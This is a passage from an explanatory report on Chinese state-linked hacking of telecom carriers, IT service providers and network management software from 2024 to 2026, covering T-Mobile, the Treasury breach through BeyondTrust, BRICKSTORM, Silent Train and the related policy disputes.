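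T-Mobile leased capacity from that provider to carry traffic between sites. The provider's staff had no accounts on T-Mobile's systems. Simon said the hackers had taken advantage of "how typical communications across networks works", not a catalogued software flaw. He would not give details because T-Mobile did not want the hackers to learn how much it knew. The disguise resembles the borrowed addresses that Talos had seen Salt Typhoon use.

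Simon and three colleagues drove to the data centre near headquarters and cut the cable with scissors. They could have disconnected the device remotely, but Simon told Bloomberg that "there's nothing that replaces cutting the cord". A physical cut also does not depend on commands to equipment that a hacker may control. The cable now hangs in a frame at T-Mobile's headquarters.

T-Mobile had less reason than most victims to establish the full extent of the intrusion before acting. Simon said the hackers had been active for fewer than ten days and had tried to access less than 1 per cent of the company's routers. But acting quickly limited what T-Mobile could learn about the hackers, who were gone when it later switched the disconnected router back on in an isolated environment.

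T-Mobile said in *An Update on Recent Cyberattacks Targeting the US Wireless Companies* (Simon, 2024) that the hackers had no access to calls, voicemails or texts, and that it could not tell whether they were Salt Typhoon or a similar group. The company's November 2026 security report presents the attack as Salt Typhoon's. According to TeleSemana (2026), a Latin American telecommunications news site, the report describes how the attackers impersonated a trusted router at the edge of the network but gives too little technical detail for outsiders to reconstruct the attack or verify its extent.

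The claims that the intrusion was short, reached a small share of routers and left customer data safe therefore rest mainly on T-Mobile's word. Simon said outside specialists had reviewed the logs and that the company had given its findings to the government, but neither has published an account that would let others check. T-Mobile also had a reputation to repair after acknowledging eight data breaches between 2018 and early 2023, including one in 2021 that exposed the personal data of more than 76 million people.

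Some of T-Mobile's defences would nevertheless have made Salt Typhoon's usual methods harder. Simon said that everyone logs in to the company's systems with FIDO2, a login standard based on physical security keys, where technically possible. Most staff do not know their passwords, which are 128 random characters long and change every week, so a hacker who recorded one in transit would have little use for it. Simon also pointed out that T-Mobile operates almost entirely in the United States, has no large wireline network and runs newer 5G equipment, so other carriers could not copy all of its advantages.

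Most of the figures in the 2026 report concern other threats. T-Mobile says SIM swaps, in which criminals take over a customer's phone number, have fallen by more than 99 per cent since 2022, and that phishing now compromises 99 per cent fewer employee logins (Keverenge, 2026, *T-Mobile says it's winning the fight against SIM swap attacks*). Attempted intrusions rose by 37 per cent in a recent twelve-month period. None of these figures shows how well T-Mobile would resist another attack from a connected carrier.

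### Singapore's four operators

Another Chinese group besides Salt Typhoon also broke into carriers. In February 2026 Singapore's government announced that UNC3886, which Mandiant links to China, had targeted all four of the country's main operators: Singtel, StarHub, M1 and SIMBA. In one case the hackers used a zero-day to get past a firewall. The government said they had taken a small amount of technical data, but it had found no evidence that they stole customer records or disrupted service.

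As with T-Mobile, the account of limited damage comes from an interested party, a government that had led the response. The agencies saw no zero-days in Salt Typhoon's operations, and an FBI official quoted by CyberScoop said that hackers still get in through "the most basic vulnerabilities". A carrier that fixed every known flaw could block many of Salt Typhoon's attempts and still be open to a zero-day attack by a group like UNC3886.

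### Chinese carriers' equipment in the United States

Between 2019 and 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American carriers, denied or revoked the licences of China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom. According to The Next Web, the orders did not require the companies to remove equipment, leave data centres or end private network links, and an August 2026 report by the House Select Committee on China counted 143 active network assets still in American facilities.

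The House Select Committee on China found that the companies' American subsidiaries were not truly independent of their parents in mainland China and Hong Kong. The committee drew on subpoenaed company records, eight sworn interviews and routing data, according to ComplexDiscovery. Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, and outside experts verified parts of the analysis.

Insurance Journal (2026) attributes the weakness partly to the American carriers, which had connected their systems to data centres and equipment that may have been linked to the three Chinese firms. Chinese officials and state media have disputed the findings.

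The evidence for the regulatory gap is much stronger than the evidence that Salt Typhoon used it. The companies' records and employees can establish what equipment they kept, but the link to the hackers depends largely on the inconclusive routing data. Congress could still decide that the risk is too high. The committee wants legal powers to remove such equipment, money to replace it, and mandatory logging until it is gone. The logging would be useful whether or not Salt Typhoon used the gap, because it could reveal any misuse of the connections.

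### Washington's first responses

In December 2024, CISA (2024) and its partners in Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued voluntary guidance for carriers on making their networks easier to monitor and harder to break into. It included basic steps such as keeping activity logs, listing every device on the network and changing default passwords, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that officials at the time did not know the full scope of the attack or how much access the hackers still had.

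The January 2025 sanctions on Sichuan Juxinhe did not visibly deter attacks, since Recorded Future saw more within a week. Sanctions may still make it harder for a contractor to do business abroad, but a company that works mainly for Chinese agencies has little foreign business to lose.

The new administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board that same month, while the board was examining the Salt Typhoon breaches. Nobody has published a review of the breached carriers comparable to the board's report on Microsoft, so outsiders cannot tell which carriers had the weakest defences or which precautions worked.

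In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA already requires carriers to secure their interception systems against intruders. Industry groups petitioned against the ruling in February, and EPIC opposed them, arguing that Congress had not passed CALEA to excuse negligent security. In November 2025, under a new chairman, the FCC voted two to one to withdraw the ruling. The majority considered the ruling a misreading of the law and preferred to rely on carriers' voluntary commitments.

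In May 2026, eight American communications companies formed C2 ISAC, a body for sharing information about threats, according to T-Mobile. It could quickly warn carriers about tricks like the one used against T-Mobile, though a warning would not oblige them to act. That trick involved no catalogued flaw, so carriers could not learn of it from a list of patches.

### The withheld CISA report and the case for mandatory standards

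In November 2026 a lawsuit by EPIC forced the release of a report that CISA had commissioned and then withheld for four years. Gallagher reports that the document, dated June 2022, found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks and warned that they "can be readily compromised from anywhere in the world". Another passage, quoted in EPIC's *Politico*, calls the combination of unlawfully acquired data and malicious network access the largest threat to the people who protect subscribers' communications.

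Senator Ron Wyden, whose office was briefed on the findings in 2023, overstated the case when he said earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose mandatory standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks. The hackers were already inside at least one carrier by early 2022, before the report was finished, and new standards would have taken time to pass and longer to carry out. The hackers also apparently did not get in through SS7, one of the weaknesses in the report. Publication might still have led carriers to look for intruders sooner, and because the government kept the warning secret, customers could not ask what their carriers were doing about it.

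The best argument for mandatory standards is that part of the harm from a carrier's poor security falls on others. T-Mobile's intruders came through another provider's router, and Talos saw hackers use one carrier mainly to reach the next. Customers cannot inspect a carrier's routers before choosing one, so competition does little to protect them. The failures were also simple enough to regulate. Regulators could ban default passwords, set deadlines for patching known flaws and require carriers to keep logs on a separate server, without dictating how they design their networks.

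Opponents argue that fixed rules fall behind attackers and that carriers end up spending money on proving compliance. The T-Mobile case partly supports this argument, because a patching deadline would not have stopped hackers who exploited no catalogued flaw. Monitoring that detected odd behaviour helped, but a regulator would find the quality of monitoring much harder to specify than a deadline. Opponents also object that a 1994 wiretapping law is a poor legal basis for general security rules, and the FCC's majority agreed. Congress could meet that objection by passing a new law.

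T-Mobile's security improvements were not entirely voluntary either. According to Dempsey's *The FCC issues cybersecurity model for the mobile telecommunications industry*, the company settled with the FCC in 2024 over earlier breaches and committed to a long list of security practices, which the regulator called a model for the mobile industry. Much of the company's work had begun before the settlement, which probably contributed little to stopping the intrusion that autumn. But the settlement shows that a large carrier can accept binding requirements and keep investing in defences that go beyond them. Such settlements bind a carrier only after something has gone wrong, while a general standard would also cover the provider whose router the hackers used to reach T-Mobile.

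## Silk Typhoon and the theft of access from IT service providers, 2024 to 2026

In late 2024, the Chinese group Silk Typhoon, which Microsoft used to call Hafnium, was stealing keys and passwords from IT service providers while American carriers were searching their routers for another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon. Silk Typhoon used the stolen keys and passwords to get into the systems of the providers' customers. The best-documented victim is the US Treasury.

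### A stolen key to the Treasury's computers

Support staff at the Treasury's central offices used a cloud service from BeyondTrust, an American access management company, to fix faults on employees' computers remotely. The Treasury Department (2024) told the Senate in a letter that hackers had stolen a key BeyondTrust used to secure this service. The key let them override the service's security, connect to employees' workstations and open unclassified documents.

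The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025) quotes BeyondTrust's account of the theft. The hackers used a zero-day in another firm's software to enter a system in one of BeyondTrust's Amazon cloud accounts, and from there obtained an API key. An application programming interface (API) is the part of a service that accepts commands from other programs, and an API key is the secret a program sends to prove it is allowed to give those commands. The key works like a username and password, but usually without a second proof of identity, because no person is present to supply one.

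BeyondTrust ran the support service from a separate Amazon account, which should have protected it from a break-in elsewhere, but the stolen key worked there too. The hackers used the key to reset passwords inside the support application. The breach affected 17 customers.

BeyondTrust did not name the vulnerable software. During its investigation it also found two flaws in its own products. CISA had evidence that hackers were exploiting both, but the details of those attacks were still unknown in February 2025. SecurityWeek's *China Hackers Behind US Treasury Breach Caught Targeting IT Supply Chain* reports that the Treasury hackers exploited flaws in BeyondTrust's software and in PostgreSQL, a common database program.

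BeyondTrust noticed odd activity at one customer on 2 December 2024, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Three days later it realised that the hackers had reached several customers, and it suspended those customers' services and revoked the key. It told the Treasury on 8 December. The hackers may have finished by then, because officials told lawmakers that the access had lasted from 30 September to 18 November, according to *Chinese hackers accessed thousands of Treasury files, including Yellen’s, officials told lawmakers* (2025). The Treasury learned of the intrusion from BeyondTrust, and its own detailed logs then helped it reconstruct what the hackers had done.

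The hackers reached 419 computers and at least 3,029 files, or about seven files per computer, which suggests that they were choosing documents rather than copying whole disks. *Chinese Hackers Accessed Yellen's Computer in Treasury Breach* (Bleiberg and Tarabay, 2025) reports that the computers included those of Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and two senior colleagues. The hackers opened fewer than 50 files on Yellen's machine. Elsewhere they obtained employees' passwords, sensitive law enforcement data and material from the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. They seemed most interested in the department's work on sanctions, intelligence and international affairs, and they worked outside office hours to avoid notice. They did not get into the Treasury's email or classified systems.

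### Microsoft's wider findings

BeyondTrust was probably one of several suppliers from which Silk Typhoon stole access. Microsoft's *Silk Typhoon targeting IT supply chain* (March 2025) describes attacks since late 2024 that used API keys and credentials stolen from privileged access management firms, cloud application providers and cloud data management companies. The hackers used them to break into the networks of those companies' customers. Once inside, they reset the default administrator account, created extra users, installed web shells and cleared the logs of their actions. They looked for documents on US government policy, law enforcement investigations and subjects of interest to China. Most of these victims were state and local governments or IT companies.

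Microsoft named neither the suppliers nor their customers. BeyondTrust fits part of the description, since it sells privileged access management products and the hackers used an API key stolen from it to reset passwords, but the description also covers other kinds of supplier. Microsoft said it had notified the affected customers directly. Other customers of those suppliers could not tell from the report that they had reason to search their logs.

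The group also used simpler methods, such as trying common passwords against many accounts at once and finding working company passwords in public code on GitHub. In January 2025 it exploited a zero-day in an Ivanti remote-access product. Inside a company's own network, it looked for the server that synchronises staff accounts with Microsoft's Entra ID, because control of that server can give access to both the network and the cloud.

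Microsoft had not seen Silk Typhoon attack its cloud services directly, but the hackers could read customers' email there by using access the customers had already given to a program or a supplier.

### From a software provider to a customer's mailbox

Suppose a law firm subscribes to an online program that files each email under the right client. The program's maker registered it once, in its own Entra ID tenant. When the law firm signs up, its administrator allows the program to read the firm's mail, and Entra ID creates a service principal in the firm's tenant, which is an account for a program rather than a person, with the permissions the administrator approved. The maker's servers log in to that account with a secret attached to the original registration. The same secret works for every other customer of the program, so anyone who copies it can log in to all of their tenants.

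In August 2025 CrowdStrike described hackers doing this. It calls the group Murky Panda and considers its activity consistent with what others call Silk Typhoon. The group had used zero-days to break into the cloud systems of at least two software providers. At one of them, the intrusion went like this:

1. The hackers entered the provider's cloud environment.
2. They worked out how its software reached customers' data.
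3. They obtained the secret attached to the software's registration. CrowdStrike is almost certain of this step.
4. They used the secret to log in as the software's service principals in customers' tenants.
5. They read the customers' email.

Unlike Storm-0558, which had to forge its tokens, the hackers got genuine ones from Microsoft's login service by presenting the right secret. No employee received a login prompt, and changing every employee's password would not have stopped the hackers.

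The customer's log would show a familiar program reading mail, which may be part of its normal function. CrowdStrike recommends looking for changes in a program's behaviour, such as a login from a new network or at an odd hour. It is also suspicious if a backup program that normally copies thousands of items suddenly opens only a few. Most organisations do not routinely check programs this way, and CrowdStrike says defenders watch this route less closely than stolen user accounts.

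Microsoft saw Silk Typhoon use a variation inside victims' own tenants. The hackers took over an application that already had permission to read mail and added a password to it. In some cases they created a new application with a name that sounded like part of Office 365. Entra ID records new applications and credentials, so defenders can find both changes. A secret stolen from the supplier is harder to notice because the hackers don't need to add anything to the customer's tenant.

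### From a Microsoft reseller to its customers

Murky Panda also broke into a Microsoft cloud solution provider, a company that sells and supports Microsoft's cloud services. To do this, its staff need delegated administrator rights, which let them manage a customer's tenant from their own company's accounts.

This reseller still used the older version of the system, called delegated administrative privileges, which divides a reseller's staff into two groups. Members of the helpdesk group can do support work in every customer's tenant, while members of the Admin Agent group have the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in Entra ID, in all of them. Microsoft's newer system lets a customer grant narrower rights.

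The hackers took over an Admin Agent's account. In one customer's tenant, they created a temporary user and added it to several existing groups, one of which could add secrets to the tenant's service principals. They added secrets to some service principals that could read email and logged in as them. They also took over other service principals that could add further secrets, which gave them another way back into the tenant.

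The hackers probably took these extra steps to keep their access. As long as they relied on the Admin Agent's account, the reseller could lock them out by disabling it. The new secrets belonged to the customer's own tenant, so they would have kept working even if the customer had dropped the reseller.

Cloud Hopper's hackers had to go from the provider's network through a jump server to a client's machine, then bring the stolen files back, using computers owned by the provider or client at every stage. Murky Panda could log in over the internet, and the mail it wanted was already on Microsoft's servers, so software monitoring the customer's own computers would have detected nothing. A single secret could also open many customers' data without a separate break-in at each. Cloud identities also help defenders, because a provider can shut a thief out everywhere by revoking the stolen secret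 once, as BeyondTrust did with its key. Hewlett Packard and its successor, by contrast, spent at least five years trying to clear APT10 from individual machines. But revocation works only if the provider knows which secret the hackers have, and it does not remove any others they have added in customers' tenants.

### Was Commvault the unnamed provider?

CrowdStrike did not identify the software provider. Help Net Security's *China-linked Murky Panda targets and moves laterally through cloud services* notes that the description seems to fit Commvault, a backup and data management company. In February 2025 hackers broke into Commvault's environment on Microsoft's Azure cloud and moved from there into customers' Microsoft 365 accounts, which hold email and files.

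The Commvault breach remains unattributed to any named group. It resembles Silk Typhoon's activity, and Commvault would fit among the cloud data management companies that Microsoft mentioned in March. But other software providers connect to their customers in the same way, and neither CrowdStrike nor Microsoft named Commvault as a victim of the group. CrowdStrike at first said that Murky Panda had exploited CVE-2025-3928, a flaw in Commvault's software, which would have been the most direct link between the group and the breach, but it then retracted the claim.

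### BRICKSTORM and a year without detection

Hackers have used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM in long intrusions at similar suppliers. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes cases that Google's Mandiant unit had investigated since March 2025, most of them at law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology firms. The hackers went undetected for 393 days on average.

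They managed this mainly by staying on firewalls, servers that manage virtual machines, and other equipment that cannot run ordinary security software. A virtual machine is a computer that exists only as software, and many can share one physical server. VMware's vCenter, which manages virtual machines, can copy one as easily as a file. In at least two cases the hackers copied important servers, including domain controllers, and could then take the password database from the copy's disk. They never switched the copies on, so the security software inside never started, and they usually deleted the copies soon afterwards.

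At another victim, the hackers repeatedly logged in to a server running a privileged access management (PAM) product. They left traces consistent with a tool that extracts and decrypts every credential the product holds. At one organisation, they installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the investigation had begun and set it to stay silent until a date months away.

Many victims' logs did not go back far enough to show how the hackers got in. Even the six months of logs that the British NCSC and its partners recommend would have covered less than half of an average intrusion. The 393-day average may not be typical of Chinese hacking in general, because it covers only victims that Mandiant investigated and leaves out undiscovered intrusions.

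The hackers were particularly interested in how software suppliers work. They downloaded source code from internal repositories and, in some cases, read the email of developers and system administrators. Yoder and colleagues think this could help the hackers find new zero-days, and that the suppliers could give them a way into their customers' systems. New zero-days and access to customers would both be more valuable than most of what the hackers could steal from the supplier itself.

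Two later cases involved managed service providers (MSPs). CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), written with the NSA and Canada's cyber agency, describes one, in which hackers had access to an organisation from at least April 2024 to September 2025. They copied the password database from a domain controller on the internal network and found credentials in it for an account belonging to the organisation's MSP, so they did not need to break into the MSP itself. They used the account to get into vCenter, where they installed BRICKSTORM. They also took cryptographic keys from a server that handles logins, though CISA does not report any forged logins.

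In June 2026 The Hacker News (2026) covered an intrusion by hackers whom Volexity calls VerdantBamboo. They had entered the victim's systems at least 18 months earlier. After the victim removed them, they used stolen administrator credentials to log in to its firewall, gave themselves remote access and installed more malware on a storage device. Investigators then found BRICKSTORM on the firewall of the victim's MSP. The hackers had infected that firewall around the same time as one of the victim's systems. Cleaning only the victim's systems would have left the hackers with access to the MSP.

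### One group or two?

Google attributes BRICKSTORM to UNC5221 and closely related groups that it suspects are Chinese. Sources disagree on whether UNC5221 and Silk Typhoon are the same group.

American officials have treated Silk Typhoon and UNC5221 as one group. According to Bleiberg and Tarabay, the Treasury's report on its breach used both names for the group responsible. An FBI affidavit that the Justice Department (2025) released in March 2025 lists both, along with APT27 and UTA0178, as names for a single body of activity. CyberScoop's *Silk Typhoon shifted to specifically targeting IT management companies* also gives APT27 as a name for Silk Typhoon.

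Google wrote in September 2025 that it did not then consider UNC5221 and Silk Typhoon to be the same group. CrowdStrike also separates them, matching Murky Panda with Silk Typhoon but using the name Warp Panda for UNC5221, as IMDA's *WARP PANDA deployed BRICKSTORM backdoor via VMware vCenter and ESXi* notes in summarizing a December 2025 CrowdStrike report.

Public evidence better supports the companies' position, which is more recent and comes from two firms that have investigated the intrusions themselves. The FBI's list may also reflect common usage more than its own comparison, since the agent was describing how others generally track the activity, and Google acknowledges that people had used the two names interchangeably. Both groups exploit zero-days in edge devices and read email through applications with broad permissions, so an early investigator could easily have mistaken one for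 the other. For now, the 393-day average should not be applied to the hackers who breached BeyondTrust.

### The cases against Yin Kecheng and Xu Zewei

The US government has named one person in connection with the Treasury breach, Yin Kecheng, a hacker in Shanghai whom it sanctioned on 17 January 2025. According to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025), Yin is affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. China's foreign ministry had already called the accusation of state involvement "unwarranted and groundless".

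In March the FBI connected Yin to four internet domains associated with the intrusion, and a judge let it seize them. The seizure required only probable cause, a much lower standard than a conviction requires. Prosecutors unsealed indictments of Yin the same day, but the South China Morning Post reported that these did not include the Treasury hack. They covered earlier intrusions, some at American defence contractors, so a trial on those charges would not require a court to decide who hacked the Treasury.

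The affidavit describes Yin's hacking as a business. In messages from 2013, he wrote about having to satisfy a "boss" and buying malware from other hacking "offices". An associate, Zhou Shuai, allegedly sold data stolen by Yin to buyers including i-Soon, the contractor whose employees prosecutors charged separately. The State Department offered a $2 million reward for each man, but both remained at large in China, according to The Record.

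Xu Zewei is one of the few defendants in these cases whom American prosecutors have been able to bring to court. Italian authorities detained him in July 2025, according to TechNadu's *Chinese National Xu Zewei Extradited for HAFNIUM Cyberattacks*, and Italy extradited him to Texas on 25 April 2026. The nine charges concern break-ins between February 2020 and June 2021, when Microsoft still called the group Hafnium, so the case will not establish who attacked BeyondTrust or the other suppliers.

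The allegations show in unusual detail how an intelligence service might direct a contractor. According to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese state-sponsored contract hacker extradited from Italy*, Xu worked for Shanghai Powerock Network and took orders from the Shanghai State Security Bureau, part of the Ministry of State Security. On 19 February 2020, Xu allegedly told an officer there that he had broken into a Texas university's network. Three days later, the officer allegedly told him to open specific mailboxes belonging to scientists working on COVID-19, and Xu later confirmed that he had their contents.

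Prosecutors allege that from late 2020 Xu and others exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange Server, which many organisations used to run their own email. The FBI says the wider Hafnium campaign compromised more than 12,700 American organisations. At a global law firm, the hackers allegedly searched mailboxes for terms including "Chinese sources" and "MSS", the ministry's initials, which suggests they were partly looking for people informing on China. In February 2021 an officer allegedly told Xu to get a list of other successful break-ins from a colleague at the bureau. If that is true, the bureau was tracking several hackers' work and sharing access between them.

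Xu pleaded not guilty to all charges on 27 April 2026, his lawyer told TechCrunch (*Hacker who allegedly carried out cyberattacks for China is extradited to US*), and went back into custody in Houston. His co-defendant, Zhang Yu, was still at large.

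## Volt Typhoon's attacks on network management systems, 2023 to 2026

While Silk Typhoon was stealing keys and passwords from IT providers, Volt Typhoon was attacking the software that such providers use to run their customers' networks. Lumen's *Silent Train* (28 October 2026) describes three years of these attacks. "Silent Train" is Lumen's name for the relay system that hid where the hackers were connecting from. Lumen's research team, Black Lotus Labs, notified hundreds of victims, and the investigations that followed uncovered at least four zero-days and probably a fifth.

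### Relay chains built for one operation

Lumen first saw consistent Silent Train activity in November 2023, shortly before the FBI took down Volt Typhoon's earlier relay network, the KV-botnet. The hackers had therefore started on a replacement before the takedown.

As with the KV-botnet, the hackers connect several hijacked devices in a chain, but they assemble a new chain for each operation. In *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026), lead researcher Michael Horka says the hackers could build a new chain in under two minutes. A session lasted about four hours on average, and the hackers then removed their traces from the devices. According to Zetter, they used each chain only once. If they returned to the same target, they came through different devices.

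Two minutes is too short to search the internet for vulnerable devices, so the hackers probably had a list of ones they knew how to break into. They used more than 27 classes of device. Horka found that they reserved particular types for particular positions in the chain, and compared the system to "an organized inventory of capabilities". *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (Zorz, 2026) mentions TP-Link and Netgear home routers, Fortinet and Cisco equipment, and servers running PRTG, a network monitoring program, or CyberPanel, which manages websites.

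Suppose an electricity company finds a suspicious login from a home router in the same city. It blocks the router's address, but the hackers were never going to use that address again. Two days later, an investigator reaches the router's owner and finds nothing on the device to show which machine had connected to it, and the rest of the chain that relayed the login no longer exists.

### Why police cannot take Silent Train down

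Police can disrupt a relay network if some part of it stays in place, as the KV-botnet's infected routers did. Silent Train has no fixed set of devices, and Horka said the number in use at any moment was "effectively close to zero". Removing one device achieves little when the hackers can replace the whole chain in two minutes. Owners could reduce the number of devices available to the hackers by patching or replacing vulnerable equipment, but they would have to do so across all 27 classes.

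A Chinese relay service that the US government disrupted two months earlier worked very differently. On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. It said QTFY, a state-sponsored group working for the private company Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, had built and run both. Greig (2026), in *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools*, reports from an FBI affidavit that the main users were the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. QTFY had exploited devices in more than 130 countries and also had customers outside the Chinese government.

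Black Lotus Labs' *Inside China-nexus cyber espionage infrastructure* (2026) explains how the service fitted together:

- QScan searched the internet for targets.
- Fast Labyrinth relayed the hackers' traffic. It made use of "airports", commercial services that help people in China get around internet censorship.
- QTRouter was a preconfigured physical device through which customers connected to the service.
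- QTProxy managed the relays and let customers choose a ready-made route or design their own.

According to Lawfare, QScan also stored nearly ten years of scans in a database that the group could consult when it wanted to attack a particular organisation. A hacker using the service therefore did not have to find vulnerable devices or maintain a relay network.

QScan and QTRouter relied on domain names written into their code to communicate and check logins, so neither platform worked once the government controlled those domains. Lumen also blocked traffic to the service's known servers. Black Lotus Labs notes that taking down a shared service disrupts several hacking groups at once, which gives police a good reason to look for such services. The disruption may not last, because the company could release new versions with different domains.

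Black Lotus Labs describes the service as a supplier that does not conduct break-ins itself, but the Justice Department lists NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate among the victims of QTFY's own intrusions. The company may have done both kinds of work. WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory Warns of China-Linked Threat Group QTFY Targeting Critical Infrastructure* (2026) adds that QTFY traded attack code with freelance hackers, which would fit a business with several sources of income. No court has tested the government's allegations.

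Shared services also complicate attribution, since an attack that arrives through one could come from any of its customers. Lumen presents Silent Train as Volt Typhoon's own system, so traffic from it is much better evidence of who is responsible. But Horka's *Lilac Typhoon Aboard the Indigo Train* describes another Chinese group that uses the same technique of chaining together hijacked home and office devices without installing malware on them.

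### The four products and their users

Three of the four products in Lumen's confirmed cases manage software-defined wide-area networks (SD-WANs). An SD-WAN connects a company's offices through encrypted tunnels over ordinary internet lines. Central software controls where each office's router sends traffic. Many companies pay a carrier or an MSP to run their SD-WAN, and the provider may manage dozens of customers from one system.

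The fourth product, N-central, manages computers. MSPs use it to install software, fix faults and watch for problems on customers' machines.

| Product | What it controls | Typical users | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versa Director | Office routers in an SD-WAN | ISPs and MSPs | CVE-2024-39717 |
| N-able N-central | Computers and servers | MSPs and IT departments | CVE-2025-8875, CVE-2025-8876 |
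| Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN | Office routers in an SD-WAN | Companies, government agencies and their providers | CVE-2026-20127 |
| VeloCloud Orchestrator | Office routers in an SD-WAN | Companies, carriers and MSPs | CVE-2026-16812 |

The likely fifth case involved Quest KACE, which organisations use to manage their employees' computers. Lumen also saw attacks through Silent Train on products from Ivanti, F5, Palo Alto Networks and others, but could not always tell whether the hackers were using known flaws.

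A network management system already has a list of the machines on the network and permission to control them. An intruder who starts from an ordinary office computer has to explore the network, identify the administrators, steal their passwords and move from machine to machine, and each step can trigger an alert. Lumen and its partners found that the hackers had used the management systems' normal functions, including remote control of computers and file transfers. The hackers also collected passwords, ran web shells in memory and, in several cases, erased or altered logs.

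If the management system belongs to a managed service provider, an intruder can use the same functions on every customer the provider serves. An SD-WAN system gives less direct access to computers, but an intruder could change the routes between a customer's offices or open a path into one of them.

The flaw in Arista's VeloCloud Orchestrator let anyone who could reach the system's web page run commands on it with high privileges and without a password, according to SC Media's *Arista patches critical command injection flaw in VeloCloud Orchestrator exploited in attacks* (2026). It affected customers' on-premises copies. Arista patched it in July 2026, and CISA gave federal agencies until 30 July to deal with it.

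In September, attackers were exploiting another serious VeloCloud flaw while some versions still had no fix (Sharma, 2026, *On-prem VeloCloud Orchestrator under attack, only some versions patched*). A third zero-day followed in October (Arghire, 2026, *Attackers Exploit Third Arista VCO Zero-Day in Four Months*). Zorz, summarizing Lumen's findings, connects only the July flaw to Volt Typhoon, so other hackers may have carried out the later attacks.

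### Versa Director and the stolen passwords, 2024

Lumen disclosed the Versa case in August 2024. It had found attacks from 12 June onwards on five ISPs, MSPs and IT companies, four in the United States and one abroad.

Providers often run two copies of Versa Director so that one can take over if the other fails. The copies communicate through a network port meant only for them. Some providers had left that port open to the internet, and the hackers used it to obtain administrator access. They then used a feature for changing the icon shown in a browser tab. Versa Director did not properly check that the uploaded file was an image, so the hackers could upload a malicious program with a picture's file extension.

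Lumen named the program VersaMem. It attached itself to the running web server and copied usernames and passwords as people logged in, before the server scrambled the passwords. It could also load more code directly into memory. Lumen concluded that its main purpose was to collect logins that would give access to the networks of the providers' customers.

Versa released a fix but pointed out that the victims had not followed its long-standing advice on firewalls. The attackers used both the flaw and the exposed port, so blocking outside access to the port would have stopped this method even before a fix existed.

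In 2024 Lumen attributed the Versa attacks to Volt Typhoon with only moderate confidence. After watching Silent Train for two more years, Lumen had more operations to compare, and it now counts the Versa attacks among the four confirmed zero-day campaigns.

### Three years inside Cisco's SD-WAN software

In February 2026, Cisco Talos reported that hackers were exploiting a flaw in Cisco's SD-WAN controller, the component that distributes routes and encryption keys to the routers. An outsider could send a specially constructed request to skip the login and use a powerful internal account. Cisco released a fix for customer-run and cloud versions on 25 February, according to Decipher's *Cisco, NSA Warn of Attacks Targeting Catalyst SD-WAN Zero Day* (2026). Talos traced the hackers' activity back to at least 2023.

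The internal account did not give the hackers complete control of the machine. Investigators working with Talos think the hackers installed an older version of Cisco's software that still had a flaw from 2022, exploited the flaw to gain complete control, and then restored the newer version. An administrator who checked the version number afterwards would have seen nothing wrong, although the logs might show the downgrade and the restart.

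The hackers also cleared logs, and Talos advises customers to be suspicious of log files that are empty or contain only one or two bytes. The most important entries to check are those for new connections between the controller and other parts of the SD-WAN. An intruder's device can look like a normal component but connect at an odd hour or from an unfamiliar address.

Talos called these hackers UAT-8616 and did not link them to a country. Cisco Talos' *Inside KeyDrift* (2026), published the same day as Lumen's report, describes hackers labelled UAT-11473 who used the same flaw to install a set of malicious programs called KeyDrift. Their targets included organisations in satellite services, defence and aerospace technology, and policy research.

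KeyDrift steals encryption keys. One of its programs hides inside the process that exchanges messages between the controller and the routers, and reads the messages after the controller decrypts them. From each message it takes a router's addresses and a 32-byte value that Talos considers the key protecting traffic between offices, according to IntelFusions' *Hackers planted key-stealing implant inside Cisco SD-WAN* (2026). It then encrypts the stolen data and can send it out in a form that resembles ordinary encrypted traffic.

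Talos found no control server address in KeyDrift for defenders to search for. Its operators sent commands within the SD-WAN's own management traffic, and an infected controller could pass them on to others. The program stopped unless it first received a code derived from the device's current date, so an investigator who sent commands without the code would have received no reply.

A stolen key is useful only to someone who also has the encrypted traffic. The hackers might copy that traffic from a carrier's router that carries it, as Salt Typhoon did with other data. SD-WAN routers replace their keys regularly, which would explain why KeyDrift collects them automatically. NSA's *Exploitation of Cisco SD-WAN appliances* (2026) recommended using a separate key for each pair of devices and sending copies of logs to another server.

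Talos is highly confident that UAT-11473's infrastructure "overlaps considerably" with Silent Train but, as IntelFusions notes, does not conclude that UAT-11473 and Volt Typhoon are the same group. If Lumen is right that Silent Train belongs to Volt Typhoon, the two must at least be working closely together, and they may well be one group. The overlap is much weaker evidence of a link if Volt Typhoon shares Silent Train with others.

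An intruder in a Cisco SD-WAN is not necessarily Volt Typhoon. Talos reported that several other groups began attacking the product through different flaws in March 2026, and that UAT-8616 had also exploited a second login bypass.

### Who the victims were and what the hackers took

The victims Lumen identified include carriers, MSPs, government networks, defence contractors and satellite companies, as well as organisations in water, energy, shipping, rail, aviation and emergency services. Zetter adds organisations involved in military communications and in collecting intelligence from maps and satellite images, and universities that do military research or train officers. Sources quoted in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said Energy Department facilities were also affected.

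Horka told Zetter that the victims all held positions of trust or had connections to important customers and networks. A small MSP with one military contractor among its clients would fit that description, even if it held no secrets itself.

Hawaii, California and Texas were the most frequent locations. Lumen links this to the military bases, communications and supply routes that would support American operations in the Indo-Pacific. The argument is strongest for Hawaii, which has few people but houses the headquarters of US Indo-Pacific Command. California and Texas are the two most populous states, so they would rank high on many lists of American hacking victims. Without knowing how many comparable organisations each state has, outsiders cannot tell how unusual the numbers are.

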